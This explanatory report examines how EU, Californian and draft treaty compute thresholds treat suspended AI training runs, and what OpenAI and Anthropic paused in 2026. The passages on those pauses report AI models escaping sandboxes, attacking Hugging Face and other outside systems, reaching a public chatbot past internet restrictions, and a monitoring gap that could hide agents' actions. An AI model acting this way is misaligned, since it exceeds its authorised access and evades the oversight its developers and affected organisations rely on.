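All of these totals exceed the EU's current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of rule would not take any of the models out of the systemic-risk class. It would matter more if the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend. A new model trained with 9.5×10^25 FLOP would then exceed the threshold only if the developer had to count the 10^25 FLOP used to generate private text.

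Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about models built from several sets of weights. Suppose the developer uses two separately trained checkpoints, one at 6.2×10^25 and the other at 4×10^25, as parts of a larger model. The Commission would add them together. Erben and colleagues would count only the larger one when a developer uses existing models as components or starting points, because combining them doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. If a developer instead merges models by blending their weights into one set, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute but count any shared base model once.

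### How accurately developers can measure the total

The resumed model is 2% over 10^26 FLOP, which is less than the likely error in the estimate. The European Commission accepts an estimate based on either hardware use or the model's size and data, if the provider judges it accurate to within 30%. Providers using the hardware method can calculate the compute for each period of training separately and add the results, which suits a run that was paused.

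Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Each has its own sources of error:

- **Hardware use.** Any error in the assumed share of peak speed carries through to the total. If two processes share a chip, its records cannot show how much work each one did, so a developer may struggle to separate training from computing that doesn't count. Switching between number formats also changes the peak speed, and assuming the fastest format can overstate the total.
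- **Model size and data.** The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves out some of the work of processing long texts. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, a more detailed calculation gave a figure about 6% higher. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and the formula works for them only if the developer counts just the active parameters. An outsider also needs details of the model and dataset that companies often keep secret.

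Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method put the resumed model at 1.02×10^26 and the other gave a figure 1.4 times lower, the mean would be about 8.6×10^25, below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which could also bring the 1.02×10^26 estimate below the threshold. If the developer resumed from its day-14 checkpoint and left out the lost training from day 15, the total would again fall below the threshold, at about 9.8×10^25.

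These margins give a developer near a threshold some room to choose a favourable figure, but much less room to restart the count after a pause, because dropping the first 6.2×10^25 operations would cut the total by about 60%.

### When a checkpoint changes hands

Under a separate rule in the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The European Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee when it assessed the risks.

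If the example developer sold its checkpoint, a buyer with a cluster of the same size would pass a third of the original compute, about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, after about five days of training. Because the original model had already crossed the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission would presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the buyer would have to send its own notice. If the buyer stopped after adding 2×10^25 FLOP, it would normally not become a provider.

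Some buyers cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original used. For them the Commission substitutes fixed figures:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The example cluster would reach that in less than a day.
- For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

A buyer of the example checkpoint therefore has good reason to ask for the seller's training records, because having them would raise the buyer's limit about sixfold.

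The one-third rule determines who is responsible for the modified model, but it does not cancel the earlier compute. A buyer that becomes a provider would probably have to include the seller's 6.2×10^25 in its total, since the Commission counts the training behind any weights a provider builds on. The guidelines do not cover what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. Three successive owners could each add 30% of the original compute, bringing the example model to about 1.2×10^26, and on a literal reading none of them would become its provider.

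Compute may also be a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, discusses comparing a model's abilities or answers before and after the change. By these measures, a short period of reinforcement learning could matter more than a longer period of ordinary training.

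The seller may also acquire duties. Under the guidelines, supplying a model to another company on the EU market for the first time counts as placing it on the market and makes the supplier its provider. This implies that selling a suspended checkpoint to a European buyer would bring the seller under the Act, even if the seller had never meant to release the model itself. If the sale takes place outside the EU, the seller can clearly rule out use of the model in the EU, and a buyer that then builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead.

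If a developer licenses its model, the treatment of a customer's fine-tuning depends largely on who controls the weights. If the customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's online service, the developer still holds the weights, and the Commission might treat the developer as the one making the changes. The computation used for fine-tuning would then count towards the original model's total. A customer that receives its own copy of the weights looks more like a separate company under the one-third rule.

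In the EU, moving a checkpoint to an affiliate should not help a developer if the affiliate trains it on the developer's behalf, because the guidelines treat that work as part of the same model's lifecycle. An affiliate that claimed to act independently might try to rely on the one-third rule, but the Commission decides such questions case by case.

California's wording leaves a larger gap. If a buyer trains the checkpoint with another 4×10^25 FLOP, the total reaches 1.02×10^26 and the model appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The seller used 6.2×10^25 and does not plan to use more, while the buyer used 4×10^25. Read literally, the law would cover the model but neither company, unless one qualified because of another model.

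The same argument could apply to a transfer between affiliates. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer does not combine their compute. A court might still treat the buyer as having "used" the compute that produced the weights it bought, or refuse to recognise a transfer made only to split the compute total.

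## What have AI companies promised to stop, and what did they stop in 2026?

When AI companies have promised to stop, they have mostly promised to stop "developing" a model that becomes too dangerous. They rarely define development, and they usually decide for themselves when it can restart. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Each stopped some kinds of work on certain models and continued much of the rest.

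### What the promises cover

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable. The pause applied to training, not to AI development in general, so a developer with a half-trained model could have complied by stopping the run and keeping the checkpoint. The "more powerful" threshold was hard to apply because a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it. None of the leading developers announced a pause in response.

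Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments do not define "develop". A company that stopped training and stored the checkpoint without using it would probably comply. It is less clear whether the company could keep testing that checkpoint or preparing data for it. Signatories must explain how outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, but they do not have to involve any.

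Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, used to be more specific. Under version 2, from October 2024, if a model became capable enough to need stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train other models of equal or greater ability until that security was ready. It would check models during pre-training and pause any run whose model had reached the first model's ability. If even temporary measures could not protect the weights adequately, Anthropic would delete them. No other promise discussed here calls for deleting a checkpoint.

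Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic used it to roll back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An outsider would find it hard to check whether Anthropic had such a lead, since that depends on what several companies have in development.

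Meta distinguishes pausing from stopping in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. If a model seems to make a catastrophic scenario easier to carry out, Meta pauses development while it investigates whether other obstacles remain. If it finds none, it stops development until it has identified adequate mitigations.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by the severe harm they could do. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of models at the highest level, Critical, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI sets that standard, so it also decides when the halt can end.

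On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them.

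On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on two questions the framework left open: whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level, and whether announcing the new controls was enough to end the halt for any work that already met them. OpenAI has since been rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

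The table compares the promises. Only the open letter asked for outside verification of the pause itself.

| Promise | What stops | What starts the pause | What ends it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The letter's publication | At least six months passing | Pause to be public and verifiable |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Developing or deploying a model | Company cannot keep risk below its own thresholds | Company finds adequate mitigations (inferred) | Company explains what role outsiders have, if any |
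| Anthropic's policy, version 2 (2024) | Training of models as capable as one that needs stronger security | Security is not ready | Anthropic puts the security in place | Periodic outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Depends on competitors | Anthropic's judgement (inferred) | No outside approval needed to continue (inferred) |
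| OpenAI's framework (2025) | "Further development" of a model | Model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard | No outside approval needed to resume |
| Meta's framework (2025) | Development of a model | Model seems to make a catastrophic scenario easier | Meta finds other obstacles or adequate mitigations | No outside approval needed to resume |

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

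OpenAI's first pause of 2026 applied to the use of a model but not to its training. The company had given some staff limited access to a model built to work on its own for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model kept looking for ways around restrictions that earlier models had accepted. In one case it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, so that it could post results to a public website. OpenAI withdrew access, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Under a pause agreement that covered only training, withdrawing access would not have counted as a pause, and the further training would have been a breach.

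The larger pauses followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes, communicated through unauthorized channels and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. It quarantined the research model's weights, restricting access to them without deleting them.

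OpenAI then took several measures that news reports often described as a single pause. Inside its research clusters, it first halted inference (running a model to get its output) on its most advanced models wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

This also interrupted training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to run to make the attempts it learns from. For many tasks it runs inside a container, a sealed-off software environment where it can execute code. OpenAI shut down the container service used for training on 20 July and restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit those restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Pre-training on stored text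 does not need these containers, and OpenAI's August announcements do not describe halting it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". It did not announce this until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gives the length of the pause but not its dates. The pause would not have covered the model chiefly responsible for the break-in, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to deploy, though the quarantine did cover it. Some training of Astra also continued in the same period. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the chip time for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models to test its new safety and security measures.

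Another measure concerned a single reinforcement learning (RL) run. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold. Two weeks later it wrote that on 28 August it had "restarted" the large run "that was previously paused". "Restarted" implies that the run had already begun, so OpenAI may have started it before July and then suspended it. OpenAI may also have used the word loosely for a delayed start. It is unclear from the posts which happened.

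Smaller training continued throughout August, and OpenAI used it to study how its models behaved and to check the new safeguards before approving the large run. By 1 September the large run was under way, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that research and work on customer products also continued during the pause.

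OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how it allocated its chips. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. For both percentages to hold, the other models must already have been using nearly three times as many chips as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, but they suggest that restricting one model mostly moved training to others. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion, writing that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

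### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause was much broader. On 20 September, a model in training was searching for a blog author in what should have been an offline copy of the web. It found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. An automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were unsure whether they should have stopped the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives this account, quoting OpenAI's own report.

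OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The wording can be read in two ways. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models, including pre-training. If it applies to the whole list, a pre-training run that used no tools could have continued. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference, which fits the second reading, although it may have left pre-training out. In its description, OpenAI also does not specify which models count as its "most capable".

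Press reports disagree about when the pause began. NDTV dates the model's escape to 2 September, while Business Standard gives 20 September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October and quoted by the Indian news agency ANI, puts the restart on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That places the start of the pause on 20 September, so NDTV's date is almost certainly wrong.

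The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The disclosure was about separate incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI stopped the first run on 20 September and extended the pause to its other leading models about five days later. The 11 days would then count from the first stop, and the wider pause would have lasted about six days.

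OpenAI decided to lift the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. Teams of AI agents did the testing and found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let the agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training.

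OpenAI resumed training the other models but not the one that had reached the chatbot. It wrote that it would "not resume training this particular model", so that run is abandoned. The statement covers only training and does not commit OpenAI to deleting the weights.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. Shelving a release is therefore poor evidence that training has ended, because the developer can train a successor from the base model, which is the most expensive part of the product.

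### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's pause was smaller and attracted less attention. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it had disclosed in July. It also briefly stopped its own tests, and for several weeks it paused the "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for those models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, except in some high-risk environments.

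An environment here is a set of tasks with a place to attempt them and a way to score the results. One run can use many environments at once, so a developer can remove those that involve hacking or internet access and keep training the same model on mathematics or writing. Anthropic's pause could therefore have left a run active, with its weights still changing, while some of its environments were on hold. None of the states in the earlier table (planned, running, suspended or abandoned) describes this well, because each applies to a whole run and Anthropic's pause applied to environments.

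In mid-August, quite possibly while some of these environments were still on hold, Anthropic held that its most capable models did not require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that this depended on the company following the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two positions are compatible if "pause" means stopping work on a whole model, but they conflict if it includes removing the riskiest tasks.

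### The pauses compared

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who decided on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model (before 20 July) | Staff use of the model | Training to correct its behaviour | Length not given; limited access restored | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, research clusters (from July) | Inference on its most advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | Inference without those tools (inferred) | Lifted case by case; some work still on hold on 26 August | OpenAI |
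| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Tests of safeguards; other research; product work | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training and evaluations | Until 28 August | OpenAI, once new requirements were in place |
| OpenAI, Astra (from 7 August) | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Astra work that did; training of other models | Lifted case by case | OpenAI |
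| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Security testing by AI agents; possibly pre-training (inferred) | 11 days from the first stop, to 1 October | OpenAI, after red-teaming |
| Anthropic (summer) | Higher-risk training environments; some cybersecurity evaluations | Other reinforcement learning (inferred) | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic (inferred) |

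In every case, the company that paused also decided when to resume. OpenAI found its own procedures inadequate, and after the Hugging Face incident it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The confusion on 20 September came less than a month after that promise.

OpenAI's new monitoring will also make short pauses routine. When the system raises one of its most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A definition of a pause would have to account for these stops as well as the hardware faults and upgrades that interrupt any large run.

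### Paused and active at once

In August, OpenAI was holding back one large training run while it trained smaller models. It was also restricting Astra and using the freed chips to train other models. An observer could accurately have said either that the company was "paused" or that it was not. The question has a clear answer only for a particular run, model or kind of work.

A developer could keep a promise to pause its leading model and still do a great deal of training. Suppose the invented developer with 120,000 chips suspends its run on day 15 and, like OpenAI, moves about 85% of the chips to other models. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day, or about 4.9×10^25 FLOP over a two-week pause. That is nearly 80% of what the suspended run had used. Reinforcement learning usually runs at a lower share of peak speed, and at 20% the total would be about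 half as large.

A pause agreement might forbid new runs and let existing ones finish, or do the opposite, so it matters whether a run is planned or suspended. Within two weeks, OpenAI described its large run both as "planned," which would make it a new run, and as "restarted," which would make it an existing one.

Calling a reinforcement-learning run "planned" can mislead, because such a run normally starts from a model that has already been pre-trained. Even if OpenAI had not begun the run it put on hold, the model probably existed and might already have been highly capable. Under the EU's counting rules, all of the model's pre-training compute would count towards the total before the run began. If an agreement treated the run as only planned, it would leave out most of the compute behind the model.

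### The case for selective pauses

A complete halt would have stopped some of the work OpenAI needed to make training safe again. The company used smaller runs to check how its models behaved before it approved the large run. It was also training models to report that a task was broken or impossible instead of looking for ever riskier ways to complete it, which required adjusting their weights. New sandboxes and monitors also need testing under realistic conditions, which means letting a capable model work inside them.

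During its September pause, OpenAI stopped tool-using inference on its most capable models. It could lift the pause only after red-teaming, and it reports using its strongest models for that work. If those models did any of the testing before 1 October, as the order of events suggests, the pause must have had an exception for them. Without one, OpenAI would have needed weaker models or human testers, and they might well have missed some of the flaws.

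Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI systems, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument supports training defensive systems, but it doesn't help much in deciding what a pause should cover, because a model that can find security flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker.

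The main criticism is that outsiders cannot judge how far a selective pause extends. OpenAI's own accounts have differed. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Five days later the company wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The first statement may have been a loose remark, but anyone who heard only that would have badly misjudged how much had stopped. Forlini made a related complaint in August, writing that it was difficult to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published its technical report on the break-in.

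Exceptions for safety work add to the problem because they depend on the developer's purpose. OpenAI wrote that "a majority" of the Astra-class training between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chips, was meant to test safety and security improvements. It did not describe the rest, which could have been nearly half. A run that tests a new sandbox can also improve the model's coding, so a developer may be honest about its purpose and still finish the pause with a more capable model.

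METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, examined the July incident and separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses in the review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They were examining security and model behaviour, which is a separate task from confirming that a run has stayed stopped.

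### Promises between companies

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for weakening its own promise. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way for companies to slow down together in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes the proposal as slowing the development of AI without halting it. It has three steps:

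1. Independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on development.
3. Governments extend the arrangement worldwide, including to countries that are not democracies, with inspections to check compliance.

A pause could happen at the second step. Companies might agree that any model able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack must pass specified safety checks before "further development or deployment". The pause would then have a clear start and end, which most of the companies' own policies lack. But the agreement would not settle what counts as further development of a model that a company has stopped training.

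Amodei also suggested that companies could limit training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Each limit would affect a suspended run differently. A limit on each model's compute would apply to the checkpoint's accumulated total. Limits on the structure of runs could cover the kind of high-risk environments that Anthropic put on hold. A limit on using AI to improve AI might prevent a company from using a stored checkpoint to write code or training data for its next model, even if the company never trained that checkpoint further.

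American competition law is an obstacle to all of these. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those made only to restrict production, as automatically illegal. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output. If the court treated the promise as automatically illegal, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

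The antitrust risk depends on the form of the promise. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would be easier to defend, but it doesn't include a pause. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and Amodei suggested that companies might need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. A company doesn't need an agreement with competitors to let evaluators work inside it, or to pause independently, as OpenAI did in August.

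Clear limits on which runs must stop, and for how long, would make a joint pause easier to check, but would probably also make it look more like a restriction on output. A vague promise to take safety seriously carries less legal risk, but it would let a company continue almost any training it wanted.

The White House accord on "super intelligence" contains no such limits, judging by press accounts. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes describe a voluntary agreement that covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. A company might choose to pause if an auditor found that its controls had failed. But none of the reported terms defines or requires a pause, so a signatory could keep every training run going and still honour the accord.

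## How would a treaty treat a run suspended when it takes effect?

No government has announced negotiations on a treaty to limit AI training. The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI risks, but its announced topics do not include training limits. For now, treaty rules for suspended runs exist only in researchers' drafts. The most detailed draft would probably let the example developer train its checkpoint for about another 35 minutes, though a stricter reading would allow no further training.

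### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the talks. The White House expected the next round by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

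Expectations for that round were modest. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people close to the negotiations, listed grading risks, reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and involving more countries as likely topics. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

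Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of their agreement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which would seem to rule out a cap on training.

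The two governments set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the meeting as still planned and proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

### What the fullest draft prohibits

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the draft's articles and explanatory notes. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new Coalition Technical Body would run it day to day. Either country could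 veto the body's decisions.

Article II defines a training run as any computing process that optimises an AI's parameters, and names pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its examples. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic continued during their 2026 pauses would therefore count. Article IV then applies three limits:

- **10^22 FLOP:** anyone planning a larger run needs approval before starting, and the technical body can monitor it.
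- **10^23 FLOP:** the agreement prohibits larger post-training runs.
- **10^24 FLOP:** the agreement prohibits larger training runs of any kind.

The example cluster would exceed the first limit in about three and a half minutes, so almost any serious training on it would need approval. The developer's government would give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The inspectors would also check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list.

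Once a run is under way, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers training safe to continue. In the company pauses of 2026, by contrast, the developer decided when to resume.

Under a separate rule for unlawful runs, a government that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it and halt it "if it is ongoing". The run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The words "if it is ongoing" suggest that the government must report a run even if it has already stopped, so a developer could not avoid the rule by suspending an unlawful run before anyone found it.

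### What the example developer could still do

Suppose the agreement takes effect on day 16, the day after the example developer suspends its run at 6.2×10^25 FLOP. Article IV has no transition period for training that began earlier. Article V gives governments 120 days to move large chip clusters into declared facilities, but Article IV does not delay the training ban until they have done so.

The definition of post-training comes closest to settling what happens to the checkpoint. It covers the usual meaning, training done after a model's pre-training, and also "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". If the checkpoint is such an AI, finishing its pre-training counts as post-training and is limited to 10^23 FLOP.

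The table shows how much training each reading would allow. Every run in it would still need approval, because each would exceed 10^22 FLOP.

| How the agreement classes the training | Compute allowed from day 16 | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training of an existing AI | 10^23 FLOP | About 35 minutes |
| Continuation of the original run | None, unless the technical body makes an exception | None |
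| New run that starts from the old weights | 10^24 FLOP | Just under 6 hours |
| Fresh run with no old weights | 10^24 FLOP | Just under 6 hours |

The developer needs another 3.8×10^25 FLOP to finish, so even the most generous reading would allow less than 3% of the remaining work.

The unlawful-run rule could also apply. The checkpoint's run is far above the thresholds, and the rule does not exempt runs that began lawfully. But the rule's word "discovers" fits poorly here, because the government may have known about the run all along. If the rule does apply, even the 35 minutes would require the technical body's permission.

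The developer's intentions matter little here, unlike under California's law. An abandoned run whose checkpoint survives would face the same limits as a suspended one, since both leave the same weights. A run that was planned but not started would count as a new run.

Articles II and IV do not require the developer to delete the checkpoint. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI, so the developer could probably serve the half-trained model to users. The developer might also use the model to write training data for a fresh run. Generating text doesn't change any parameters, so on a literal reading this computation would not count towards the fresh run's 10^24 FLOP. But inspectors would see the data before approving the run, and could refuse if the method was not on the approved list.

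This treatment gives developers a reason to rush to finish training before the agreement takes effect, because a finished model stays available while an unfinished one can't advance much beyond its last checkpoint. If the example developer learned on day 15 that the ban would begin in ten days, it could keep training and pass 10^26 FLOP before then.

### Is a half-trained checkpoint "an AI created" before the agreement?

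Article II does not define "created", but it defines AI broadly, covering computing systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. The example checkpoint would almost certainly qualify, since it has already received more compute than Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The phrase "any training" also suggests that the rule is not limited to refining finished models.

However, the notes seem to be about finished models. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had released the weights of many. Governments could not realistically stop people using those models, so the 10^23 limit is meant to prevent large modifications to them. A developer could argue that a model is not "created" until its pre-training ends, and that the notes were never meant to cover checkpoints on a company's own disks.

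That argument could easily backfire. If the model is unfinished because its pre-training is still going on, the developer is continuing a run that has already used 62 times the 10^24 limit. To get the six hours in the table, the developer would have to argue both that the old pre-training never ended and that resuming it starts a new run with a new count. An inspector would have little reason to accept both, so the developer would more likely get 35 minutes or no time at all.

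The definition works less well for runs suspended very early. Suppose the developer stopped after two hours, at about 3.4×10^23 FLOP. If the checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the developer could add only 10^23, for a total of 4.4×10^23. Deleting the checkpoint and starting again would allow 10^24, more than twice as much. Starting again allows more total training for any run suspended below 9×10^23 FLOP, which the example cluster reaches in a little over five hours. Such an early checkpoint also may not perform tasks well enough to count as an "AI" at all.

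### Do successive post-training runs add up?

Article IV prohibits "any post-training run exceeding" the limit. It refers to a single run, and neither Article II nor Article IV requires adding up a model's post-training across several runs. They also don't define when one run ends and another begins.

Read literally, this would let the developer finish the model in pieces. It could train for 9×10^22 FLOP, save a checkpoint and start another run from it. Each piece would take about 32 minutes, and about 420 of them would bring the model to 10^26 FLOP. But the inspectors would have to approve every piece and would presumably notice that each began where the last one ended.

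Smaller pieces would be harder to catch through approvals, because the agreement lets developers conduct runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. About 3,800 runs just under that size, lasting three and a half minutes each, would complete the same work in about nine days plus restart time. The developer would then escape detection only if the agreement's separate chip monitoring missed the runs.

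The technical body would have good grounds to treat such a series as one run. Nobody would describe Meta's often-interrupted Llama 3 pre-training as hundreds of separate runs. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and according to the notes, the post-training limit exists to prevent large modifications. But this depends on interpretation, and the agreement would be safer with an explicit rule.

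Thousands of unconnected people may fine-tune copies of the same openly released model. If the limit applied to all post-training of that model combined, one group could use up the allowance for everyone else. Counting each copy separately, and carrying its total over to later versions made from it, would avoid this but would require records that many small users don't keep.

### Why the limits are so low

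Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute they use, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the sensible choice is to brake.

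The 10^24 FLOP limit is a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI estimates that a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. It chose a limit below existing models partly because it expected the agreement to take one or two years to take effect. According to research that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and MIRI believes the recent trend is faster. After two years at the slower rate, a 10^24 FLOP run could produce a model as capable as one that takes 9×10^24 FLOP to train today.

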